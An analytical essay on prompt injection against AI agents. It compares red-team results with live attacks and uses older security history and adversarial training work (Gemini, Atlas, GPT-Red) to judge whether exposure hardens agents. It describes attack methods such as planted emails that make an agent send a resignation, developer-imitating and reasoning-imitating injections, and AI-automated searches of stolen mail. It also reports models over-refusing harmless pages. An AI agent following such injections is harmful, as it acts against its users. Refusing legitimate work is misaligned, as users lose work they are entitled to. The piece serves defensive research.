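| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% |

Sonnet 5 resisted the adapted attacks far better than any other model, but it followed the original text in 21 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K2, which did worst against the adapted attacks. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a ranking of models by their resistance to strong attacks can be wrong for weak ones.

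This doesn't refute the strict form of the argument, because no model withstood the adapted attacks. A model that did might well have ignored all the original attacks too. The order could differ, for example, because a less capable agent accepts an instruction but fails to carry it out, or because a more capable one follows an instruction it judges harmless.

Models also follow injections that they can recognise. When Chen and colleagues separately asked the models whether each page contained an attack, the models flagged the page in 74% of the cases where they had followed an injection. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. Some of these cases were probably harmless, because the researchers counted even a change of tone as following the injection.

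### When ignoring the text is wrong

The argument from strong attacks to weak ones also holds only if an agent should always resist text written to steer it. But on GitHub, only 2% of the hidden text aimed at agents is hostile, and some of the rest sets legitimate rules for visitors. For example, the OpenHands projects tell agents not to edit the section of a pull request in which a person vouches for the testing. An agent that ignored all hidden text might fill in that section and defeat its purpose. The Fleet project also asks agents to state which tool and model they are. In the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined, the agent did so, which seems right.

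An agent has to judge both who wrote an instruction and whether that person has the authority to give it. For example, the maintainers of screenpipe ask every agent to put a promotional header on the files it creates, even in other projects. Maintainers can reasonably set rules for contributions to their own code, but they have no authority over a user's other files. An attack success rate doesn't measure how well an agent makes this distinction.

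Caution can also stop an agent from doing its job, as when two Claude models gave no answer to many of the replayed GitHub attacks. Chen and colleagues' detection tests show the trade-off between catching injections and raising false alarms. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections but flagged 14% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25–30% of pages. If each refusal counts as an alarm, its false-alarm rate rises from 7–9% to 20–24%. These models were acting as detectors, so the rates could differ when they work as agents.

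Other pages, such as the endlessly loading one that Google found, are meant to waste an agent's resources. The user loses time and pays for the computing, even though the page's owner steals nothing. About a third of the injections in Chen and colleagues' benchmark are meant to disrupt the agent's task. The Arena gave the agent one turn and scored whether it took a specific harmful action, so it could not measure how long an agent would keep reading. A test for this would record how much time and computing the agent used before it gave up, and whether it then finished the rest of its work.

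Chen and colleagues compare ten benchmarks and list only their own, *BrowseSafe++*, as containing attacks from live pages. It also has a clean copy of every page and a user task with an expected answer, so a developer can check whether an agent completes the task with and without the injection. An older benchmark, NotInject, tests whether detectors raise false alarms on harmless text. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent follows the instructions it should follow.

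Developers could use the GitHub census to fill that gap. Nakibly and Babo replayed only the 43 attacks, but developers could also replay the other published findings. They could then check whether an agent follows a project's rule when a maintainer wrote it and ignores the same text when a stranger wrote it.

### Why mass attacks stay crude

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* offers an economic explanation for the difference between attacks that experts can build and attacks that people meet. An attacker who attacks *N* users makes a profit of

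**P(N) = N × Y × V − C(N)**

where *Y* is the share of attacks that succeed, *V* is the average value of a success and *C(N)* is the total cost. Reaching twice as many users doubles a targeted attacker's costs but hardly changes a spammer's.

Suppose a mass attacker and a targeted attacker have the same budget, which lets them reach *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ users. The targeted attacker earns at least as much only if

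**(Yₜ ÷ Yₛ) × (Vₜ ÷ Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ ÷ Nₜ**

Herley applies this to a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If that income just covered the cost, the same money would pay for 386 hours of work at the US minimum wage. An attacker who spent an hour on each victim would reach 386 people, about 1/900,000 of the number the spammer reached. A higher success rate makes up little of this difference. In one experiment, adding personal details to fraudulent emails raised their success rate from 16% to 72%, or 4.5 times. To make up the rest, the targeted attacker has to find victims worth far more than average.

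The spammer can't afford to personalise the emails either. Each one earned $0.000008, so making it 4.5 times as effective would add less than $0.00003, and researching the recipient at all would cost more than that.

The same calculation applies to agents. The table below uses invented numbers. In it, the mass attacker plants one hidden text on many pages, and the targeted attacker pays a skilled person $50 to study each agent.

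| Attack | Agents reached | Total cost | Success rate | Value of a success | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack | 1,000,000 | $500 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $500 |
| Targeted attack | 100 | $5,000 | 20% | $100 | −$3,000 |
| Targeted attack on valuable agents | 100 | $5,000 | 20% | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Targeted attack written by AI | 100 | $100 | 20% | $100 | $1,900 |

The targeted attack has a 20% chance of success, 20,000 times that of the mass attack, but it loses money unless a success is worth more than $250. A red teamer could report the 20% rate correctly even though owners of ordinary agents might never encounter the attack.

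Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* adds that an attacker targeting one person needs to find only that person's weakest defence, but this weakest-link rule does not apply to mass attacks. An attack on a million people has to be profitable on average, so its result depends on all of their defences together.

A targeted attacker also has to find the profitable victims, and Herley later calculated how hard this can be. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the attacker needs a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among users worth attacking as among everyone else. For comparison, a mammogram is about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it.

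The search is much easier on GitHub, because public projects show which agents they run and what those agents can do. This may be why so many of the attacks in the census targeted large companies' projects.

A profit-based model explains why skilled theft is rare on the open web better than it explains the other text agents meet there. Some of that text comes from pranksters and from site owners who want to keep bots away, and they don't need to make a profit.

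### When AI does the tailoring

The last row of the table shows how much the calculation changes if an AI model can study an agent for $1. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will let criminals attack many people and tailor each attack to its victim. They also expect attacks on less popular software. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. The same could be true of agents that companies build for their own use.

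Carlini and colleagues tested how well a language model can search a victim's files, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. Without human help, the model also found material for blackmail, including signs of an executive's affair.

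The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole Enron collection, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. That is 40 to 67 cents per employee, and model prices have fallen since. *Hack for Hire* found dozens of underground services that charged $100 to $500 for a targeted attack on a single email account. These prices aren't directly comparable, because the services promise to break into the account, while the Enron test assumes that the attacker already has access. Even so, the cost of reading a victim's mail is no longer much of an obstacle.

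A model's mistakes also matter less to a thief than to most users of AI. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinates, the thief loses only about 10% of the income.

Chen and colleagues' adapted attacks are the most direct evidence about agents, because AI models did all the rewriting. The adapted attacks succeeded more often than the original text partly because they had up to 64 tries instead of one, but repetition alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If each try had an independent 0.49% chance of success, as the original text did against GPT-5.5, at least one of 64 tries would succeed 27% of the time, whereas the adapted attacks succeeded 65% of the time.

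The rewritten attacks were much better at changing what agents said than what they did. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted the agent to give a certain answer, and in 8% of tasks where the attacker wanted it to change files, messages or other data. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Attacks tailored with little effort may therefore become a problem for recommendations and summaries first.

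The attacking program could watch the agent work and start again after each failure. An outside attacker can't do this to someone else's agent, but can practise on their own copy of a public product.

These studies show that AI can tailor attacks, but they don't show that criminals already use it this way on a large scale. Google expects attacks on agents to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals are automating their work. On GitHub, the number of attacks did not rise between June and September 2026.

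### Software flaws that nobody exploits

Software security has a similar gap between possible and actual attacks. Researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, but FIRST, an international association of security response teams, estimates that only 2–7% of published vulnerabilities are ever seen in real attacks.

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which helps organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each vulnerability in the next 30 days. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. Its inputs include the vulnerability's age, the software's maker and whether anyone has published working attack code.

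Suppose a company has 1,000 unfixed vulnerabilities, can repair 100 this month, and will face attacks on 50 of them. If it picks at random, it will repair about five of the 50 in time. If it picks the 100 with the highest EPSS scores, and these include 30 of the 50, it will repair six times as many. The company still has to consider the possible damage, because EPSS estimates only how likely an attack is. A flaw with a low score in a hospital's main database may deserve attention before a flaw with a high score in a test machine.

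Developers could rank red-team findings in the same way, but they would need records of which attacks people use, and the best records are in their own logs. The comparison is limited because an attacker can reword an injection that has stopped working, whereas a software update can close a vulnerability for good. A technique that nobody uses today can also spread quickly once someone sells a tool for it.

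### A stress test and a sample

Red-team attacks can be useful without being typical. A developer deciding whether an agent may send money needs to know what a determined attacker could make it do, but a sample of injections from the web would mostly test whether it prints random numbers on request. A good score on such a sample is also little guarantee that an agent will resist adapted attacks. GPT-5.5 followed only five of the 1,024 original injections, but attackers who could adapt them succeeded against it in about two thirds of the tasks.

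The owner of a shopping agent can't use its failure rate in red teaming to predict how often it will fail in a normal month, or how often it will refuse a harmless page. To estimate those rates, developers need a representative sample of agents' visits that includes harmless and legitimate instructions as well as attacks. They would have to refresh the sample regularly, because people change the instructions they put on web pages.

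The sample must also be large, because failures are rare. Five failures in 1,024 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.1%. Reliably distinguishing a model that fails 0.5% of the time from one that fails 1% takes roughly 5,000 tasks per model. The test set of *BrowseSafe++* has 9,175 pairs of pages, so developers could already make a comparison of that size.

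## Whether exposure to attack hardened earlier computer systems

AI agents will meet attacks whether or not anyone studies them, and some of those attacks could be useful. The hope, which comes from older computer security, is that systems become safer the more people attack them, because attacks reveal faults that developers then fix.

Five things must hold for this to work:

1. Someone notices the attack.
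2. The developers find the fault behind it.
3. Their fix reaches the people who use the system.
4. The fix stops more than that one attack.
5. New faults arrive more slowly than old ones disappear.

If any of these fails, attacks can do damage without hardening the system much. People don't repair a fault if they never notice the theft that exploited it, and a filter that blocks only the exact wording of one email lets a reworded version through.

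### Old code in OpenBSD

Some of the best evidence that software can become more secure comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. Ozment and Schechter chose it for *Milk or Wine* (2006) because if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, systems with less careful developers probably wouldn't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. OpenBSD's developers keep every past version of the code, so the researchers could trace when each vulnerability appeared and when it was fixed.

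Code from the oldest version in the study made up 61% of the lines in the newest version and accounted for 87 of the 140 vulnerabilities. Reports of vulnerabilities in this original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model of the report dates estimates a rate of one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also implies that people had found about two thirds of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave roughly 40.

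The old code seems to have improved, but slowly. Half of the faults reported in it took more than two and a half years to find. New code also offset much of the gain, as shown by the study's counts for its first seven and last seven versions, which each cover about three and a half years.

| Reported faults | First seven versions | Last seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| In the original code | 55 | 29 |
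| In code added later | 18 | 31 |
| In the whole system | 73 | 60 |

Reports for the whole system fell by only 18%, which could be chance. However, OpenBSD's developers also made faults harder to exploit, for example by randomising where programs keep data in memory. The counts don't reflect this progress, because a less dangerous fault still counts as one report.

Ozment and Schechter also did not know how hard people were looking for faults. If half as many people had searched the old code in the later years, reports could have halved even if just as many faults remained. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to the Mozilla and Tomcat projects changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Fewer fixes could therefore mean that fewer people were working on security, or that there was less for them to do.

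The reports could also come from anyone, including researchers who found a fault by reading the code. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of searching for faults than about the value of being attacked.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell. New code showed no such trend, with some releases adding many vulnerabilities and others few. The systems seem to have improved because people kept repairing old code, not because programmers learned to write safer code.

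Part of the fall in recorded faults is artificial, because the count includes only faults that somebody has found. A tenth of OpenBSD's faults took more than seven years to fix, so the newest releases look safer than they are.

Firefox started with far more vulnerabilities per line than OpenBSD and lost them faster. Shi and colleagues attribute the faster decline to Firefox's bug bounty, but they didn't compare periods with and without the bounty, and Firefox had a much larger community of developers. Results from large-scale automated testing are also hard to interpret. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously feeds malformed input to open-source programs, had helped to find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023, but that count doesn't show how many faults remain or how quickly programmers add new ones.

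### Rescorla's doubt and the replies

Two years before the OpenBSD study, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for a similar decline by counting the vulnerabilities in single releases of four operating systems, including 111 in Windows NT 4.0 and 106 in Solaris 2.5.1. A release comes out with a fixed set of faults, so if repairs were depleting them, reports should have become rarer over the years. None of the four releases showed a statistically significant downward trend.

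Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Even when all 1,391 vulnerabilities were pooled, which exaggerates any decline, half were still undiscovered after about two and a half years.

These results don't show that the supply stayed constant. The best estimates for three of the four operating systems showed a decline, and the samples were too small to reliably detect a slow one. The data were also poor, because the public database that Rescorla used often recorded only roughly when a fault first appeared. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing the code itself.

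Rescorla went on to argue that if the supply of faults is very large, publishing one can do more harm than good. A researcher who finds a fault can stay silent or tell the software's maker, who then releases a fix. The announcement also tells criminals where the fault is, and many users install the fix late or never. Staying silent is a bet that no criminal will find the same fault. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

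**p × (S + A) > A**

where *p* is the probability that a criminal would otherwise find the fault, *S* is the damage from secret attacks before the fix, and *A* is the damage from attacks after the announcement. If secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as later ones, *p* has to be above 91%. Rescorla thought that *p* was usually close to zero, because two people searching a huge pool of faults would rarely find the same one.

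*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tested that assumption with Microsoft's security bulletins. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities in the bulletins. In 14 cases, or one in 13, at least two people had found the same vulnerability independently. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and the data could include a second finder only if they reported the vulnerability before the fix came out, usually within a few months of the first report.

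By Rescorla's formula, silence would still be better at a probability of one in 13 unless secret attacks did more than 12 times as much damage as later ones. But a fault can last for years, which gives criminals more time to find it. The security company Flashpoint quotes an estimate by the research institute RAND that other people find about 5.7% of secret vulnerabilities each year. If that rate held for ten years, the probability would reach 44%, and the damage threshold would fall from 12 times to about 1.25 times.

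Duplicate discoveries are weak evidence of how many faults remain, because people don't search at random. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticises researchers for treating discoveries as independent. Many searchers use the same tools and follow the same fashions. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries, the shared code that programs use to open images. In a rush like this, people can find all the obvious faults in one place while many remain elsewhere.

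The OpenBSD study addresses only part of Rescorla's argument. It supports the idea that repairs can reduce the number of faults, but announcing those faults can still harm users more than it helps them, even as the program improves. Rescorla also acknowledged that this balance could change if developers fixed faults without revealing them or if users installed fixes automatically.

### The quiet months after a release

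A system can also look safe because attackers haven't learned it yet. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of the releases, people took longer to find the first vulnerability than to get from the first to the second, although a new release should be weakest on its first day, when nobody has repaired the easy faults. The median time to the first vulnerability, a period Clark and colleagues call the honeymoon, was 110 days.

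The effect is moderate. If people found faults at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one in half of all releases. The observed share ranged from 49% to 71% depending on the year. The 700 cases are also not independent, because releases of the same program have much of their code in common.

In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a new release was also in an earlier version. People had overlooked it for at least one release, so it can't have been very easy to find. When the first vulnerability was new, the honeymoon before its discovery was almost twice as long, relative to the wait for the second vulnerability, as when it was inherited. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers who already know the old code have a head start on any release that reuses it.

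Other factors could also contribute. Few people use a new release in its first months, so attackers have less reason to study it. The discovery of a first flaw may also lead others to search the same part of the program and find a second one sooner.

OpenBSD's early history fits the idea of a learning period. People reported 16 faults in the original code in the first year of the study, 11 in the second and 24 in the third, and the numbers fell after that. Anyone judging OpenBSD after two years would have thought that its original code was already improving.

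About a fifth of releases had no honeymoon, because they still contained a vulnerability that was already public when they came out.

### The Windows worms

Between 2001 and 2004, several worms spread among Windows computers faster than their owners could respond. In July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, according to CAIDA. Slammer infected at least 75,000 in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had already released fixes for the flaws that both worms exploited.

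| Worm | Began to spread | Time since Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | about a month |
| Slammer | January 2003 | six months |
| Blaster | August 2003 | 26 days |
| Sasser | April 2004 | 17 days |

The fixes existed, but too few owners had installed them. The announcements may also have helped the worms' authors, the harm that Rescorla's formula includes. But Rescorla notes that owners repaired their machines faster when attackers were exploiting a fault, as with Code Red, so a worm can speed up repairs on the machines it has missed.

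Microsoft changed how it wrote software and how it delivered fixes. In January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company soon paused work on Windows to train programmers and review code. In 2004 it made the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security checks, mandatory in product development. That August it released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default and urged users to accept automatic updates.

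The firewall blocked incoming connections that the computer had not initiated. It could therefore stop a worm like Blaster even on a machine without the fix, as well as worms that exploited faults nobody had found yet. Large worms became rarer but did not disappear. Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, and WannaCry spread around the world in May 2017. Both exploited faults that Microsoft had fixed weeks earlier. Many criminals also turned to attacks through web browsers and email attachments, which the firewall did little to stop.

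It is harder to tell whether Microsoft's code improved. Clark and colleagues report Microsoft's comparison of Windows Vista, which it built under the new rules, with Windows XP. In Vista's first year, people found 66 vulnerabilities in Vista and 119 in XP, or 45% fewer in Vista. But attackers had been studying XP for six years by then, and people had found only 28 vulnerabilities in XP's first year. Comparing the two systems' first years is also unfair, because more people may have been searching for vulnerabilities by 2007. About 61% of Vista's vulnerabilities came from earlier versions of Windows, so the new rules for writing code could not have prevented them.

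### Two decades of spam filtering

Spam filters are the closest older parallel to AI models under attack, because many of them also learn from examples. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that learns from a user's own mail. It estimates, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam, then combines the most telling words:

**probability of spam = a ÷ (a + b)**

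where *a* is the product of the words' spam probabilities and *b* is the product of one minus each of them. If two words have spam probabilities of 97% and 90%, the result is 99.7%. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted ones.

Spammers responded by adding innocent words. If the message above also contains two words with spam probabilities of 5% each, its spam probability drops to 45%, and Graham's filter would let it through. Lowd and Meek measured this trick in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past the two filters they tested. When the spammer could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough.

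Spam filters recovered because users kept supplying new examples. Once people have marked enough spam padded with ordinary words, a retrained filter gives those words less weight. Retraining can also make wanted mail look more suspicious, because it contains the same words. Spammers then tried other tricks, such as putting their text in images, and email companies began to rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a sender's past behaviour.

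Spam filtering has worked very well for users. Google reported in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 10,000 wanted messages a year would have fewer than five misfiled.

However, the security company Kaspersky still classified about 46% of all email as spam in 2023. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including protection and wasted time, while spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million worldwide.

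Filters have done much less against emails written for one victim, despite years of exposure to mass spam. Americans reported losing $2.9 billion in 2023 to criminals who impersonated a colleague or supplier by email, according to the FBI. Each of these messages may go to one person and contain nothing unusual, so a filter has few examples to learn from.

### Why some systems improved

Attacks that cause obvious trouble, such as worms that crash computers or spam that fills inboxes, are the most likely to lead to repairs because the people affected want them stopped. A secret break-in may go unnoticed. Rescorla cited an estimate that attackers can use a secret vulnerability for only about a month before someone discloses it. Flashpoint quotes a RAND estimate that an average of 6.9 years pass between the private discovery of such a vulnerability and its disclosure. Some people may keep a vulnerability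 for years without using it, but a month is clearly too short as a general rule. A web page that nudges an agent towards a worse product may also go unnoticed.

Control over how fixes were delivered also made a large difference. An email company can retrain its filter and protect every user the same day. Microsoft depended on millions of owners to install fixes, which is why automatic updates mattered so much. The most valuable fixes protected against a whole class of attacks, as the XP firewall did.

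People disagree about whether repairing individual faults can ever be enough. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, explains that the answer depends on how common faults are. If they are rare, each repair removes a meaningful share of them, and the repaired fault is probably one that criminals would have used. If they are plentiful, as Schneier thinks, criminals can use others. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), the security analyst Dan Geer thinks faults are scarce enough for a government to buy them all and have them fixed.

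Both views could be partly right. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that faults are rare enough in a single well-studied program for repairs to help, while programmers elsewhere add new code faster than anyone can check it. This fits the evidence from OpenBSD, where the oldest code improved while additions brought new faults. The argument also implies that one hardened program is weak evidence that all the software a person uses is safe.

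The programs in these studies are not typical either. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers pay attention to security, and Clark and colleagues chose programs for their popularity. Email and Windows survived because large companies could afford to defend them. Adobe repaired its Flash browser plugin for years under heavy attack but retired it at the end of 2020.

Studying only the programs still in use can overstate how much attacks improve security. Suppose criminals attack 100 programs. Sixty become safer because their developers have the money and skill to respond, while the other forty get worse until their users leave. A researcher who studies the remaining programs ten years later will find that all of them improved under attack, but will miss the forty that got worse. The same caution applies to AI agents, since products that fail badly may disappear before anyone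 studies them.

### Faults without a line to correct

Programmers usually repair an ordinary program by changing particular lines of code. Shi and colleagues relied on this to date the vulnerabilities in their study. For example, a 2011 repair to Firefox deleted three lines, and the researchers looked up when programmers had last changed each one. If a program is vulnerable because it doesn't check the length of its input, a programmer can add the check. Every attack that depended on the missing check then fails, whatever text it contains, and the rest of the program works as before.

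A language model has no such line. Its tendency to follow a stranger's instruction comes from the same billions of numbers as its useful behaviour, including its ability to follow its user's instructions. A developer can train it on examples of an attack, but can't tell by inspecting those numbers which other attacks the training will stop. Ye and colleagues' redesigned injection, for instance, worked on models that had resisted the standard one. The training can also change unrelated behaviour, so the developer has to test everything again.

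It is hard to tell whether a model is running out of weaknesses, because nobody has a reliable way to count them. Ozment and Schechter counted 87 distinct faults in OpenBSD's original code, but two injections with different wording might exploit one weakness in a model or two. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, much like the steady reporting rates that worried Rescorla. The models did not change during the competition, however, so the result shows only that attackers had not run out of texts that worked.

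Replacing a model also differs from updating an operating system. OpenBSD's developers kept most of their old code and the repairs in it. A newly trained model may be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor resisted, unless the developer tests it on those attacks and retrains it where necessary. A new model might also have a honeymoon period, with fewer successful attacks while attackers learn how it behaves. This period could be short, because many attacks that work on one model also work on others.

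Agents have one advantage over the Windows computers of 2003: most people use agents through a company's servers, so the company can update everyone at once, often without revealing what it fixed. In Rescorla's formula, this makes the damage after a weakness is announced very small, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing weaknesses. The advantage is smaller for models that people download, because old copies stay in use.

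Some safeguards around a model, such as a mandatory request for the user's approval, are also ordinary code that developers can repair line by line. Like the Windows XP firewall, they can protect a system even when nobody has found all of its weaknesses.

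## Training and updating agents on the attacks they have met

Spam filters kept working because email companies could retrain them on messages users reported. Developers of AI agents now do something similar. They collect attacks, train the model or its filters to resist them, test the result, release it and start again.

Suppose a line hidden in a product review has made the vacuum-cleaner agent recommend the wrong product. The developer reproduces the failure, then generates variations of the line and places them on other pages. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of this kind of training, describes two ways to use them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy recorded examples of an agent that ignored the line and finished the comparison. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer then tests the new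 model on unfamiliar attacks and on ordinary tasks, because a model can resist attacks by giving up whenever it sees a suspicious sentence, which would make it useless for shopping.

The attacks can come from live use or from an automated red team, a program that writes attacks and revises them based on how the agent responds. Live attacks show what people are trying, but a developer learns of them only after someone has planted them, and only if a detector or a user notices. An automated red team can find weaknesses before any outsider does, but it works within the scenarios and goals the developer gave it, so it may miss attacks that a criminal would think of.

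*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of the attacks Google uses to update the defences of Workspace, its set of office products: human testers, automated red teaming, rewards for outside researchers and public disclosures. The list does not include users' own traffic, although some of the disclosed attacks may have come from real use. Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate and add it to a catalogue. A tool called Simula then generates variants, some for retraining the defences and some for testing them. When a threat is urgent, staff can instead change a fixed rule, for example to block a certain pattern of text, which is faster than retraining a model.

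Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates. Testing a filter on new variants of a catalogued attack can show that it has learned more than the exact wording, but the filter could still miss an attack that works in a different way.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team for the company's browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker revises the injection using a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It repeats this several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

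In one attack, the program put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

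OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks that the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. The company can imitate techniques from live attacks and use them in the same process, but it does not report how often it does this.

The update's effect is hard to judge because OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after it. A company spokesperson also declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably decreased, according to the technology news site Tech Digest. OpenAI expects the loop to reduce the risk over time but considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

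### Old attacks and new ones

Google DeepMind published figures from before and after training that show how misleading a test on old attacks can be. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini conversations that contained invented private details, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained an injection. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the private details to the attacker. Creating an injection that usually worked against Gemini 2.0 without safeguards cost less than $10.

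The researchers used automated methods to generate thousands of successful injections. They trained Gemini 2.5 on responses that ignored the injections and carried out the user's request. When they replayed attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then used three attack methods to search for new injections that worked on Gemini 2.5. The table compares the best injection each method found for each model.

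| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than in the replay. Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking text, almost stopped working, but TAP and Actor Critic, which write ordinary sentences, remained effective. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the best calendar attack still worked almost every time.

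These figures don't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, and Shi, Lin and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. The researchers also used the same attack methods in training and testing, so an unfamiliar method might have succeeded more often.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules) and found an even larger gap. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The researchers chose an attack method for each defence and adapted it to that defence's design, which raised most of the success rates above 90%. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every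 case tested.

Three of the 12 defences involved training a model on known attacks. A fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, succeeded in every case tested. Many of these attacks imitated a message from the system's developer. The models had apparently learned to resist the training examples but not to check who was giving the instruction. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness.

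Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a large computing budget and, for some defences, feedback such as a filter's confidence score. Few people who plant text on web pages have either, so a defence that failed this test could still help in ordinary use. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### An attacker that learns along with the model

Earlier research on image recognition suggests a better method. Nasr and colleagues report that training on a fixed set of attacks failed there too, but that training helped when researchers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. This protected the model only against the kinds of attack used in training.

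OpenAI has since applied this idea on a very large scale. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking a group of other models while they learned to resist it. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Once the defenders could resist one attack, GPT-Red had to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

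GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI also used it against an AI agent running a real vending machine. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested whether this helped it resist harder attacks and attacks on unfamiliar tasks. In one test, OpenAI trained the model on the half of the attacks that had worked less often and tested it on the other half. It also left some sets of tasks, and all coding tasks for agents, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the test attacks, depending on the test. The model had clearly learned more than the wording of its training examples,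 but it still often failed against the stronger attacks. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors.

Progress against a known type of attack was faster. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that look like the model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the Arena that OpenAI replayed. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of them succeeded.

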